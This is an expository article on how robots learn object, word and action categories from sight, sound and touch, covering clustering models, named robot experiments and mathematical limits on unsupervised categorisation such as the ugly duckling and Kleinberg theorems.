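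The robot can then predict words in the way it predicts hardness, by adding up P(word | k) × P(k | sight, sound and touch). It can also use a word to predict the sensations that usually accompany it. In their 2018 survey, Taniguchi and colleagues propose treating this prediction of sensations through categories as a robot's understanding of a word. The method works less well for words such as "red", because red things occur in many of the robot's categories, so knowing an object's category helps little in predicting the word. Nakamura and others later built versions that run several categorizations side by side, each giving more weight to certain senses, so that a robot can form a category of red things as well as one of bottles.

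The clustering itself used no correct labels, but Araki and colleagues' online method did use people's words to choose among clusterings. A household robot meets objects one at a time and cannot store all its raw data for ever, so the method runs the sampler on the new object only. It starts from the old counts multiplied by 1 − λ, where λ is a "forgetting factor". With λ = 0.1, for example, a count of 10 becomes 9. The results depend on λ, on α and on the order in which the objects arrive, so the program ran ten or more versions with different settings and kept those that best predicted the volunteers' words.

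Unlike a child, the robot also started with a vocabulary and some grammar. To learn words from speech without them, a robot has to work out where one word ends and the next begins, which requires combining MLDA with another model.

### Connecting several models

Nakamura and colleagues designed SERKET, short for Symbol Emergence in Robotics tool KIT, to build large models from smaller ones that remain separate programs. Their first example has three MLDA modules. One sorts objects by sight, sound and touch, and another sorts people's movements by the angles of their joints. A third groups the results and can learn, for instance, that bottles go with drinking and spray cans with spraying. This partly relaxes the independence assumption, because how an object looks and how a person handles it no longer have to depend on the same category.

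The modules exchange probabilities. Suppose the object module gives an item a 60 per cent chance of being a bottle and a 40 per cent chance of being a spray can. The person in front of the robot is making a spraying movement, so the third module sends back 10 per cent for bottle and 90 per cent for spray can. The object module multiplies the two sets of probabilities, which gives 0.06 for bottle and 0.36 for spray can. Scaled to add up to 1, these give an 86 per cent chance that the item is a spray can. The object module then uses this result to update its category tables. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, linking the modules raised the accuracy of the object categories from 72 to 94 per cent.

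This exchange works when the possibilities are few enough to list, but an utterance can be divided into words in too many ways. The speech recogniser therefore sends MLDA a sample of candidate divisions, and MLDA picks one that fits what the robot has seen, heard and felt. If "bottle" fits the object better than a similar-sounding string, the recogniser updates its vocabulary to make "bottle" more likely next time. Nakamura and colleagues gave the robot a model of speech sounds in advance, but it learned the words from scratch.

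### How many categories?

Researchers must set the number of categories before running MLDA. Araki and colleagues chose theirs by asking nine volunteers to sort the 50 objects. The volunteers made between 8 and 14 groups and agreed most when there were 11, so the robot was given 11 categories. *Multimodal Object Categorization Based on Hierarchical Dirichlet Process by a Robot* (Nakamura, Araki and colleagues, 2013) replaced LDA with a model that estimates the number from the data.

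The basic idea is the *Chinese restaurant process*, in which customers tend to join tables that already have many people but sometimes start a new one. Okitani and Hagiwara (2026), in *Multimodal Person Concept Model for Person Identification under Varying Observation Conditions*, use it in a simple form for a robot that learns to tell people apart. They recorded six people for about three minutes each and cut the recordings into 108 clips of ten seconds. At first every clip is a group of its own. The program then goes through the clips one at a time and gives each possible group a weight:

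Existing group: (number of other clips in the group) × (how well the clip fits the group)

New group: γ × (how well the clip fits a new group)

A new group has no members to compare the clip with, so the program draws its properties at random from a broad range of possible groups. Okitani and Hagiwara set γ to 0.75. If an existing group has 18 clips and the new clip fits it and the new group equally well, the weights are 18 and 0.75, and the new group has a 4 per cent chance. If the clip fits the new group 100 times better, the weights are 18 and 75, and the chance rises to about 81 per cent. The program is therefore likely to start a new group only when a clip fits the existing ones poorly.

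The *multimodal hierarchical Dirichlet process* applies this idea twice, because an object has many features and several objects can share a category. In the usual metaphor, each object is a restaurant in a chain, its features are the customers, and the categories are dishes that every branch can serve. The program seats each feature at a table in its own restaurant with a probability proportional to the number of features already there, or at a new table in proportion to a constant λ (not the forgetting factor). It then assigns each table a dish in proportion to the number of tables in the whole chain that serve it, or a new dish in proportion to γ. As before, the program multiplies all of these by how well the features fit. The counts at a table include features from all the senses, so a distinctive sound can help to create a category for objects that look ordinary.

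This removes the need to fix the number of categories, but the designer must still make other choices that affect it. When Okitani and Hagiwara compressed the features to four numbers per sense, their program found six groups in six out of ten runs and seven in the other four. With the original 512 numbers per sense, it never found six. The differences in fit were so extreme that the clips hardly moved between groups, and the number of groups stayed the same after the first round.

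A program can also find the right number of groups but sort the data into them incorrectly. When Okitani and Hagiwara used only the words people spoke, the program found six groups in half of the runs, but the groups had almost no relation to the six people.

Instead of codebooks, their system uses visual features from CLIP, a neural network trained on images and their captions, and sound features from a similar network called CLAP. These features are continuous, so each group has an average and a spread for each number in the features instead of a table of probabilities. The robot received no labels for the six people, but CLIP learned which visual differences matter partly from captions written by people.

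### Self-organising maps

A *self-organising map* groups similar inputs without a probability model. It is a grid of units, each with a list of numbers that serves as its typical input. Khacef, Rodriguez and Miramond (2020), in *Brain-inspired self-organization with cellular neuromorphic computing for multimodal unsupervised learning*, describe the standard method. For each input v, the program finds the unit whose list w is closest to v. It then moves that unit and its neighbours on the grid towards the input:

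new w = w + ε × h × (v − w)

Here ε is the learning rate and h = exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance on the grid from the winning unit and σ is the width of the neighbourhood, so h falls from 1 at the winning unit towards 0 far from it. When σ is 5, a unit five steps away has an h of 0.61, so large parts of the map move together. When σ has shrunk to 1, the same unit hardly moves. The map first forms a rough overall order and then adjusts in detail, and similar inputs end up at neighbouring units.

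Khacef and colleagues trained one map for each sense and linked the maps by *Hebbian learning*, which strengthens the connection between units that are active at the same time. They tested the method on written and spoken digits, and on hand gestures recorded by a camera and muscle-activity sensors. If the written "7" and the spoken "seven" keep occurring together, the unit for one comes to activate the unit for the other. This serves much the same purpose as cross-modal inference in MLDA, but it links the senses directly rather than through a shared category.

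The method assumes that inputs with similar numbers belong together and that sensations at the same moment come from the same thing. The designer usually picks the size of the grid. More importantly for the grounding problem, the map has no boundaries between categories. One region shades into the next, as Harnad's icons did. Khacef and colleagues added the boundaries afterwards, using a few labelled examples to decide which class each unit stood for. For handwritten digits, labels for 1 per cent of the examples were enough.

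### Neural networks that learn their own features

Araki and colleagues' codebooks were finished before the robot learned any categories, so the categories could not affect which features it used. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that can learn features from the data by compressing its input into a short code and learning to reconstruct the input from that code. A multimodal autoencoder compresses data from several senses into one code, so it can fill in a missing sense from the others. *Robot Concept Acquisition Based on Interaction Between Probabilistic and Deep Generative Models* (Kuniyasu, Nakamura and colleagues, 2021) joins an autoencoder to MLDA so that the system learns features and categories together.

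Other systems represent each category as a cloud of points in the space of codes instead of using MLDA. Researchers first tried one such design on physical objects, and *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) extends it to categories of emotion. This approach assumes that members of a category have codes close to one another, and that the details needed to reconstruct an input are the ones that matter for sorting it. The second assumption can fail when an important detail is small. In a picture of a bottle, a hairline crack takes up far less space than a large printed label, but the crack may matter more to a robot that has to carry water.

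*HiMaCon* (2025) learns categories of actions, such as lining up the gripper with an object. It trains on recordings of expert demonstrations, which include two camera views and readings of the robot's own position, but no labels for the steps of a task. The program hides some of these inputs at random, and the network reconstructs them all from the rest and a code for what is going on at that moment. The program counts a run of similar codes as one step. A strict similarity threshold gives short steps, such as aligning the gripper, and a loose one gives longer steps, such as moving a cup to a container. The codes are continuous rather than drawn from a codebook, partly because a codebook can only hold a fixed number of entries.

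MLDA assumes that the senses are independent once the category is known, while *HiMaCon* assumes nearly the opposite. It is trained to find codes that leave the senses as informative about one another as possible. For instance, when a robot opens a container, the visible turn of the lid and the force on the hand occur together whatever the container looks like. The method assumes that such relations stay the same across objects. This seems reasonable for opening jars, but the researchers and the demonstrators still chose which tasks the robot would learn from.

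In some networks, clustering is part of the training. Higuera, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile Beyond Pixels*, trained a network called Sparsh-X on about a million unlabelled samples of touch from a fingertip sensor, which records vibration, motion, pressure and images of its soft surface deforming. A "student" network receives partly hidden data and predicts which cluster a "teacher" network assigns to the same contact, on the assumption that a contact should stay in the same cluster when part of the data is missing. The clusters change during training and act as temporary labels that no person has written. The trained network produces a general description of touch, not a set of named categories. Higuera and colleagues trained a further program with labels to test whether this description distinguished a bottle of rice from a bottle of lentils.

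*Contrastive learning* trains a network to match up data that belong together. *Cross-Modal Visuo-Tactile Representation Learning with Action Chunking Transformers for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) applies it to a robot's sight and touch. One network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each touch reading combined with the robot's joint positions. Training makes the two lists more similar when the image and touch reading come from the same moment, and less similar when they come from different moments.

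For example, suppose an image has a similarity score of 2 with the touch reading recorded at the same moment and 0 with one other reading. A common formula turns these scores into a probability of e² / (e² + e⁰), or 88 per cent, for the correct match, where e is about 2.718. Training adjusts both networks to raise this probability. The recording times replace labels, but training again produces a space of similarities, which a clustering program still has to divide into separate categories.

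This method depends on sight and touch containing the same useful information. *Factorized Contrastive Learning* (2023) points out that a robot's cameras and force sensors may each have information the other lacks. *What to align in multimodal contrastive learning?* (2024) proves that, when the senses share most of the useful information, matching them can capture only the shared part.

A full drinks can and an empty one may look identical but give way differently when the robot squeezes them. Their images don't show which touch reading belongs to which can, so recording the difference doesn't help the network. MLDA has to account for every touch feature, including those with no counterpart in the image, so it can still use the squeeze to tell the two cans apart.

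## What have robots learned from their own senses?

Robots have learned to group household objects much as people do, and to connect a few dozen words with those groups. In the largest experiment, a robot spent a month handling 499 objects. In nearly all of these experiments, people also talked to the robot, so the scores measure what it learned from its senses and speech together.

### Fifty household objects

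Araki and colleagues scored their robot's answer for each object against the sorting on which their nine volunteers most often agreed. That sorting divided the 50 objects into 11 classes, such as plastic bottles, shampoo, soft toys and yarn. Nobody told the robot any object's class, but it did receive descriptions of some of the objects, and it scored higher when more objects were described.

Averaged over 100 trials, the online method scored about 70 per cent when the robot had words for 5 objects and 90.8 per cent when it had words for 35. Araki and colleagues also gave example results for a batch method, which keeps the data for all the objects and goes through them repeatedly:

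| Method | Words for 5 objects | Words for 20 objects | Words for all 39 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 69% | 85% | 92% |
| Batch | 76% | 82% | 100% |

Descriptions of five objects can cover at most five of the 11 classes, so the robot must have learned much of the grouping through sight, sound and touch. But a score of 70 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because in another test the robot scored about 30 per cent after learning a single object.

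The words also improved the robot's score in that test. The robot had words for 15 objects. It scored 73.0 per cent with the best fixed forgetting factor, and 83.1 per cent when the program instead kept whichever settings best predicted people's words.

In the experiment by Araki and colleagues, the robot always had words for at least five objects, so the results cannot establish that a robot can form human-like categories of objects without human language. Taniguchi and colleagues cite Araki's online learning as a sign of this in their 2015 survey, and they may be right.

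When the robot had few words, it tended to group plastic bottles with shampoo because they made similar sounds, and yarn with soft toys because they felt alike. These groupings count as errors only because the volunteers put the objects in separate categories. A category of yarn and soft toys would be useful to someone who wanted to know which objects were soft.

Araki and colleagues then had the robot describe 11 objects it had not learned, one from each class. It produced every word that was at least half as probable as its most probable word, about three per object. Its accuracy was about 50 per cent when 10 of the training objects had words and 79.4 per cent when 35 did. It could apply a class name such as "plastic bottle" to a new object even if the name had occurred only once in training. Some mistakes affected only part of a description. The robot confused noodles with a spray can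 because they looked similar, so it gave "noodle" and "spray" the same probability. It wrongly called the noodles "hard" but correctly predicted the word "sound".

The 2012 robot did poorly on "red", which Araki and colleagues attributed to red things belonging to many categories. The robot probably could not distinguish colours, which may be a simpler explanation. It described image patches in the same way as their later robot, whose visual features contained no information about colour, according to *Online Learning of Words by Robots* (Araki, Nakamura and Nagai, 2013). The later robot sometimes learned a colour word because the objects in a category happened to have similar colours, and then applied the word to new objects of quite different colours.

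### Finding words in speech

Without the vocabulary that the 2012 robot had, a robot receives speech as a string of sounds with no gaps, such as "thisisaplasticbottle".

Taniguchi and colleagues describe how infants deal with the same problem. The sound "tle" often comes after "bot", whereas almost anything can come after "bottle". Eight-month-old infants can find words from such regularities alone. Sight also helps. If a child hears the same stretch of sound in two sentences while looking at a bottle, that stretch may well be the word for it. Stress and pauses provide further clues.

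Deb Roy and colleagues built an early system that found words by relating raw speech to what its other sensors recorded at the same time. People supplied the speech, but nobody transcribed it or labelled the objects. According to Taniguchi and colleagues, the resulting vocabulary was imperfect but showed that such learning was possible.

Taguchi and colleagues similarly had a mobile robot learn words for places, by pairing each spoken sentence it heard with its estimate of its own position. If people say "this is the kitchen" and "we are in the kitchen now" in the same part of a building, the robot can connect "kitchen" with that area. It doesn't need a camera or a hand to do this.

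Taguchi's program chose its list of words by *description length*, favouring the list that gave the shortest total record of the data, including the list itself. If the list has too few words, the program must record long strings sound by sound, but adding too many makes the list itself long. The designers supplied a model of speech sounds but no vocabulary. In later studies mentioned in a 2018 survey by Taniguchi and colleagues, robots also formed the categories of places for themselves.

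Speech recognition errors make it harder for a robot to connect words with objects. The Japanese word for a soft toy is *nuigurumi*. If the recogniser sometimes misses the first sound, the robot learns two words, *nuigurumi* and *uigurumi*, and the evidence connecting the word with soft toys is split between them. Araki and colleagues had found earlier that the robot's categories were only slightly worse when the recogniser got about 20 per cent of the speech sounds wrong, but the error rate in real lessons was often higher.

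Nakamura, Araki and colleagues (2013), in *Multimodal LDA and Unsupervised Word Segmentation for Learning Word Meanings*, used the robot's categories to correct its hearing. A person described 50 objects from 10 categories aloud. For each utterance, the program worked as follows:

1. It kept the 10 most likely strings of speech sounds.
2. It divided each string into words in 20 different ways, which gave 200 candidates.
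3. It learned categories from all the other objects.
4. It used these categories to calculate which candidate best fitted the way the object looked, sounded and felt, and kept that one.

For a soft, silent object, this favours *nuigurumi* over *uigurumi*. The program used the categories to choose a candidate for every utterance, then improved the categories by learning them again from the corrected words.

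When the program considered one candidate per utterance, it found 255 different words, many of them variants of one another. With 200 candidates, it found 208 words and put 90 per cent of the objects in the right category. Most of the improvement came from considering several strings of sounds. With ten strings, each divided in only one way, the program categorised 88 per cent of the objects correctly. With a single string divided in 20 ways, it was less accurate and found 238 words. Mishearing therefore seems to have been a bigger problem than misplacing word boundaries.

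Nakamura and colleagues still gave the robot a ready-made model of speech sounds, which an infant has to learn. *Unsupervised Multimodal Word Discovery* (2022) describes a method that learns the sounds and the words together, again using the sight, touch and sound of objects. The method discovered words better than those it was compared with.

### A week of lessons, then a month

In the 2013 study of word learning, Araki and colleagues tested how much a robot could learn in a week. One person taught it for three to five hours a day, giving 200 lessons on 125 objects from 24 categories. The robot began with a model of speech sounds but no words, and the teacher could describe the objects in any way.

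The robot added 924 entries to its dictionary from the teacher's 1,055 utterances. Of these entries, 632 were meaningless strings and 234 were near-copies of real words. The remaining 58 were real words, about one for every 18 utterances. They were 40 nouns, 10 adjectives, 4 verbs and 4 function words, such as the Japanese for "this" or "is".

The meaningless strings did less harm than their number suggests, because the program let similar entries support one another. When it counted one word, it also added to the count of any similar word, with the weight

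(word length − number of changed sounds) / word length

A nine-sound word with one sound missing added 8/9 to the count of the full word. Variants of *nuigurumi* therefore reinforced one another, while a garbled string that resembled nothing else counted only once. As a result, meaningless strings made up only about 10 per cent of the word data.

The robot's categories improved until about the 120th lesson, and then their accuracy went up and down. The snacks and cookies came in boxes that looked and felt alike, so the program kept merging and separating them. More lessons could not easily fix this, since the robot never opened the boxes.

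Araki and colleagues also showed the robot 24 new objects and had people judge whether the words it produced were suitable. The score started fairly high, fell, and then rose again. The high early score was misleading because the robot mostly produced words such as "this" and "is", which suit any object. The score fell when the robot began to use words that could be wrong.

In a smaller experiment on how teachers behave, four men in their twenties with no previous knowledge of the robot each taught it about 20 objects. The robot responded to two of them during the lessons, for instance by saying words it had learned. One of these two used shorter and shorter sentences while the robot kept getting the name wrong, then more complex ones after it named an object correctly in the ninth lesson. In the lessons with responses, sentence length rose with the accuracy of the robot's categories, with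 a correlation of 0.50. Four people are too few to show how teachers generally behave, but the results suggest that, besides supplying words, a teacher can adjust the difficulty of the lessons to what the robot has learned.

*Online Joint Learning of Object Concepts and Language Model* (2016) reports a much longer experiment, in which a person spent over 100 hours teaching a robot using 499 objects. A Japanese conference paper on long-term learning by Nishihara, Aoki and colleagues, *階層ディリクレ過程を用いたロボットによる概念と言語の長期学習*, describes it in more detail. The lessons lasted three to five hours a day for about a month. The two-armed robot looked at, gripped and shook the objects, which included drinks bottles, sweets, rattles, computer mice, keyboards and comics. Its program estimated the number of categories itself and used the categories to correct misheard words, much as in the 2013 method.

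Nishihara and colleagues compared this program with one that used the speech recogniser's output without correction. The correction made a large difference:

| Test | With correction | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
| All 499 objects, after learning them | 61.7% | 38.1% |
| The last 50 objects, before learning them | 86.0% | 46.0% |

The percentages measure how closely the robot's sorting agreed with a person's. Surprisingly, the robot did better on objects it had not yet learned. The 50 new objects were probably an easier test because they fell into only about 20 categories.

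Both programs received speech, so the comparison measures how much it helps to hear words more accurately. Neither this comparison nor Araki's experiment shows how well the robot would have done without words. People also supplied the model of speech sounds, and the visual features came from a type of neural network that usually learns from labelled photographs.

At the start of the month, the new program recognised speech less accurately than the simple one because it had little data to learn words from. It finished about 8 per cent ahead.

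Both programs produced more categories than the human sorting. Around the 140th object, however, the new program created a category to which almost every object partly belonged. About 75 per cent of the words in this category were function words, such as "this" and "is". From then on, the number of categories grew at about the same rate as in the human sorting.

Nishihara and colleagues think the new category helped the robot focus on what was distinctive about each object. This makes sense because the model treats an object as a mixture of categories, so one category can account for the words people use about everything and the others can account for differences. The robot also became more likely to produce words such as "this" when it was unsure what an object was. Nishihara and colleagues compare this with young children, who often use such words. The resemblance may be superficial, since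 the robot's tendency follows from how often the teacher used those words.

In their 2018 survey, Taniguchi and colleagues report that the robot learned about 70 appropriate words during the month. It worked with four times as many objects as the earlier robot but learned only about a dozen more words than that robot had in a week. The two studies may have counted differently.

### Categories before names

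In the experiments so far, people's words helped to shape the categories. Henry and Kennington (2024), in *Unsupervised, Bottom-up Category Discovery for Symbol Grounding with a Curious Robot*, wanted the categories to come before the words. They put a small robot with a camera in a white box, 76 by 51 centimetres, along with a toy cat and a toy elephant. On each turn, the robot rotated, drove up to 8 centimetres forwards or backwards, recorded what it saw and returned to the centre. It took 300 turns in about three hours.

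The robot chose one movement in ten at random and the rest using a simple model of curiosity. Before each movement, the program predicted what the camera would show, based on what had followed similar movements. It also tracked how quickly its predictions were improving for different ranges of movement, and favoured the range with the most improvement. A blank wall soon becomes easy to predict, so looking at it again does little to improve the predictions. They can keep improving for longer with a toy that looks different from each distance, so the robot may spend more time looking at it.

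The program formed the categories by dividing up the possible movements. When it had more than 30 observations in one range of movements, it split that range at a certain angle or distance. In the later experiments, it chose the split that made the images within each side as similar to one another as possible. This produced 16 unlabelled categories.

Sixteen categories is a lot for a scene with only two toys and some white walls. Each category is a range of movements that lead to similar views, such as turning far to the left and then driving forwards. Some categories capture what Henry and Kennington call "cat-ness", but only from close by. The categories seem closer to viewpoints than to kinds of object. If someone moved the cat to the other side of the box, the learned ranges would probably no longer lead to the same views.

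Henry and Kennington tested whether the categories were distinct enough to name by training a small classifier for each one and running it on observations it had not seen. The first version of the robot used CLIP, the network trained on images and captions, to describe what the camera showed, and its classifiers identified 5 of the 16 categories correctly. The second version used DINOv2, a network trained largely without labels, and identified 6. Guessing would get one in 16 right.

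Henry and Kennington attribute more than half of the errors to categories that looked almost the same, and they compare these errors to human error. This explanation is reasonable for some of the images they show. But in the second version, the classifiers gave the same answer for 9 of the 16 categories, which suggests that many of the categories were not really separate.

The researchers gave the robot no names, but they provided a white background and a brightness threshold that removed it from the images. The threshold would be useless in a furnished room. The researchers also put a symbol on the elephant that helped the robot find its way back to the centre. Henry and Kennington left the next step for later work. In that step, a person tells the robot what its categories are called.

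### Experiments since 2025

Newer robots can learn from much more sensory data, but their designers often have a different aim. Higuera and colleagues' touch network, for example, does not form categories that someone could name. Okitani and Hagiwara's robot, which learned to tell people apart, is closer to the earlier experiments, but it had only six people to distinguish.

*CAVER* (Macesanu, Folefack and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns how the appearance of objects relates to the sounds they make. Araki's robot shook every object in the same way, so it could learn nothing from the sound of a solid block of wood. The CAVER robot has a 3D-printed tool on its gripper that makes objects produce sounds. Its program combines an object's overall look, local appearance and sound, which the robot can use to distinguish materials or play a tune by ear.

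CAVER also chooses what to explore. It prioritises the objects it is most uncertain about, so that it finds surprising sounds with fewer interactions. Curiosity instead led Henry and Kennington's robot to favour movements where its predictions were improving. If an object sounded different every time, CAVER's rule would keep favouring it because its sound would stay uncertain, but Henry and Kennington's rule would not, because the predictions would stop improving. Macesanu and colleagues supplied the tool, the form of the audiovisual data and the rule for exploring, while the robot gathers the pairs of sights and sounds itself.

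A robot that learns from several senses can still depend on human labels. Taniguchi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Sinapov and colleagues' robot performed ten actions on 100 objects and recorded what it saw, heard and felt. The robot learned to sort the objects into 20 categories, but people supplied the correct categories during training.

*Beyond Sight* (2025) is a recent example on a larger scale. Its robot arm has two cameras, touch sensors on both fingers, a microphone and a motion sensor. The training data came from 26,866 runs in which people controlled the arm with a virtual-reality headset. The method uses language to connect the senses. The researchers tested grasping on 24 objects from the training data and 32 new ones. They included sound only in the button-pressing tasks.

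In this approach, people choose the movements that produce the sensations, and language helps determine how the robot uses those sensations. A robot may learn to grasp unfamiliar objects very well this way, but its success would be little evidence of which categories it could have found by handling the objects on its own.

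## Which categories can be found without a teacher?

A robot can find a category on its own if the members form a tight group in its sensor data, well away from everything else. Many useful categories don't form such groups, so the robot needs some further signal to find them, which need not be names supplied by a person. Several mathematical results explain why Araki and colleagues' robot could not tell from sensor data alone whether yarn belongs with soft toys.

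### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that if every possible property counts equally, any two different things have the same number of properties in common. A duckling then resembles a cygnet as much as it resembles another duckling.

Harnad illustrates this with a cygnet standing between two ducklings. There are seven ways to pick out one or more of the three birds, and we can find a property for each:

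| Property | Birds that have it |
|---|---|
| Leftmost | First duckling |
| Grey | Cygnet |
| Rightmost | Second duckling |
| Yellow | Both ducklings |
| Left of the second duckling | First duckling and cygnet |
| Right of the first duckling | Cygnet and second duckling |
| A bird | All three |

The ducklings share two properties, being yellow and being a bird. The first duckling and the cygnet also share two, being left of the second duckling and being a bird. The cygnet and the second duckling share two as well. Adding more descriptions would not change these counts, because a description such as "has webbed feet" applies to the same three birds as "is a bird". In general, any two of n things belong together in 2^(n−2) of the 2^n − 1 possible classes. For ten things, any two share 256 of the 1,023 classes.

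Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, looks for the mistake in this argument, since nobody believes that a raven is as much like a writing desk as it is like a magpie. The argument already works with three birds, so it doesn't depend on the world having infinitely many properties, as some philosophers claim. Others deny that every description corresponds to a real property. Blumson replies that many of these stricter views have the same problem. On one of them, he argues, each thing has at most one property, so no two things resemble each other at all. He proposes weighting properties by how natural or important they are, so that being yellow counts for more than being left of the second duckling.

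A robot has such weights before it senses its first object. For instance, none of the features that Araki's robot used recorded whether one object was to the left of another. Two soft toys were closer together in its data than a soft toy and a spray can, so the theorem does not prevent a robot from finding groups. But it implies that the groups depend on which sensors the robot has, which features its program computes and how much weight each feature gets. A program that gave enough weight to stripes, for example, would group a zebra with a barber's pole rather than with a horse.

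Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a more general theorem that also covers a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so these observations fit both the prediction that later emeralds will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. The observations support the first prediction over the second only if the learner already favours "green" over "grue".

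### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

Once a designer has fixed the features and their weights, a program can calculate the distance between any two objects. We might hope for one best rule for turning these distances into groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying every distance by the same number, as when we switch from centimetres to inches, leaves the groups unchanged.
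- **Richness.** The rule can produce any grouping of the objects, given suitable distances.
- **Consistency.** If we move objects in the same group closer together, and objects in different groups further apart, the groups stay the same.

A rule can easily meet any two of the three conditions. A rule that keeps joining the nearest groups until there are exactly five is scale invariant and consistent, but it is not rich because it can never produce six groups. A rule that joins all objects less than 5 centimetres apart is rich and consistent, but it is not scale invariant because its groups can change if all the distances double.

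A rule that joins objects less than half the largest distance apart is rich and scale invariant, but not consistent. Suppose A and B are 6 centimetres apart and C is 10 centimetres from both. Half the largest distance is 5, so the rule leaves all three objects separate. If C moves to 20 centimetres from both, half the largest distance becomes 10, and the rule joins A and B although neither has moved.

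A robot with fixed sensors can often do without scale invariance. Its pressure readings come in fixed units, so it need not treat a set of light touches like a set of hard squeezes with the same proportions. It can use a fixed threshold, but the distances do not determine what that threshold should be. The theorem also concerns rules that must work for every possible set of distances. It leaves open whether a particular kitchen contains obvious groups of objects, and it does not directly cover MLDA, which uses counts of features rather than distances between objects.

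Part of the difficulty comes from demanding a single set of groups. Suppose a program puts all bottles in one group. We then greatly shrink the distances among glass bottles and among plastic bottles, but only slightly shrink those between glass and plastic bottles. Every distance within the group has shrunk, so consistency requires the program to keep one group, even though there are now two obvious ones. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, let the program produce nested groups instead, so glass bottles and plastic bottles can be separate groups within the larger group of bottles. They proved that infinitely many methods then meet versions of all the conditions, along with a requirement that the order of the objects makes no difference.

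These methods can disagree with one another, but a robot using any of them would find the groups that are sufficiently well separated. This guarantee does not cover several popular ways of building nested groups, such as repeatedly joining the groups with the smallest average distance between them. They fail the conditions even in the versions that Kuroda and colleagues adapted to allow more than two groups to merge at once.

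### More than one set of hidden causes

A robot might avoid hand-picked features by learning what causes its sensor data to vary. Researchers call a learned description *disentangled* if each real cause changes only one number in it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no method can learn such a description from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the method and the data.

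Suppose a robot sees boxes whose width w and height h vary independently, each following a bell curve with the same spread. We can describe the same boxes by

u = (w + h) / √2

v = (w − h) / √2

Here u is roughly the size of the box and v is how wide it is relative to its height. These two numbers also vary independently and follow the same bell curves. Making a box one unit wider changes only w in the first description, but it changes both u and v by 0.71. Both descriptions account for every picture equally well, so no number of pictures can show whether the real causes are width and height or size and shape. Locatello and colleagues' theorem extends this to two or more independent causes and to distributions other than bell curves, where infinitely many alternative descriptions always exist in which every cause affects every number.

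They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods with six settings each, 50 random starts and seven sets of pictures whose causes they knew. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variation in how well the models separated the causes. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the rest was due to the random start. The researchers also could not reliably identify the good models without labels. When they chose settings that had worked well on another set of pictures, the results were at least as good as those from a random choice in only 59.3 per cent of trials. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) extended the experiment to over 14,000 models and eight data sets, with the same conclusion.

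Only some of the alternatives the theorem allows could affect clustering by distance. Replacing w and h with u and v rotates the data without changing the distance between any two boxes, so a program that groups boxes by distance finds the same groups either way. Other alternatives distort distances and could change the groups.

A body also helps. A gripper that closes on the sides of a box measures its width but not its height, which gives the robot a reason to prefer one description over the other. The theorem assumes a learner that only receives separate, unlabelled observations. Locatello and colleagues suggested studying learners that interact with things, know which observations belong together, or receive observations in time order, and most robots can do all three.

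### Boomerangs, chicks and mushrooms

Harnad reaches a similar conclusion from psychology. In his deliberately exaggerated example, the only shapes in the world are boomerangs and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A system could sort their images by exposure alone, because images of each kind have much more in common with one another than with images of the other kind. He thinks unsupervised learning also accomplishes some harder tasks, such as picking out edges and keeping track of a shape as it turns.

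Experts say that learning to sort newborn chicks by sex takes years of practice with corrections from a master. The task is difficult for two reasons, which need not occur together. The differences between the sexes are tiny compared with everything else that varies between chicks, and there are several correct ways to sort them. A program that sorted the chicks perfectly by species would have made no mistake, but it would be no use to a farmer who wanted hens. Harnad illustrates the second difficulty with a table, which is also furniture, hardwood and perhaps an individual called "Charlie".

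To see how both difficulties affect a clustering program, suppose a forager finds 200 mushrooms. Their caps are 1, 3, 9 or 11 centimetres wide, with 50 mushrooms of each width. Half of each width have a faint ring on the stem, and these are the poisonous ones. The program represents each mushroom by its width and by 1 for a ring or 0 for no ring. It looks for the groups with the smallest total squared distance between the mushrooms and the average of their group:

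| Grouping | Total squared distance |
|---|---|
| Two groups, small and large | 250 |
| Two groups, ring and no ring | 3,400 |
| Four groups, one for each width | 50 |
| Four groups, small and large, each split by ring | 200 |

The program groups the mushrooms by width both times. With eight groups, it would finally separate mushrooms with rings from those without, but nothing would lead it to combine the four ringed groups or avoid eating them. More mushrooms of the same kinds would not change this.

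A designer could represent a ring by 10 instead of 1. The total for small and large then rises to 5,200, while the total for ring and no ring stays at 3,400, so the program divides the mushrooms by ring. But only someone who already knew that rings mattered would choose that number. The forager could also learn that rings matter from feedback. If it eats some of the mushrooms, the ring predicts every case of sickness, while width predicts sickness no better than guessing.

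Feedback cannot help if nothing the forager senses indicates the poison. Harnad distinguishes categories that are *underdetermined*, where the right features are present but hard to find, from cases that are truly indeterminate. A forager that cannot see the ring faces an indeterminate case, and would need a better camera or a sense of smell.

Harnad's division therefore seems right for a learner that only looks for groups in the data it receives. His claim that most categories in our dictionaries need feedback is harder to assess, because it depends on how many of them stand out to human senses and on what could substitute for correction.

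### What can replace a teacher?

A learner may be able to find categories by looking for agreement between its senses. In *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data* (1994), Virginia de Sa noted that the sight of a cow often comes with a moo, though not with the label "cow". Her method gave each sense its own classifier and trained the two to disagree as little as possible. She showed that reducing disagreement was a sensible approximation to reducing the number of errors in each sense, and tested the method on measurements of spoken vowels. It worked particularly well when the two senses confused different categories, so that each could correct the other. For example, hearing can correct sight when two animals look alike but sound different.

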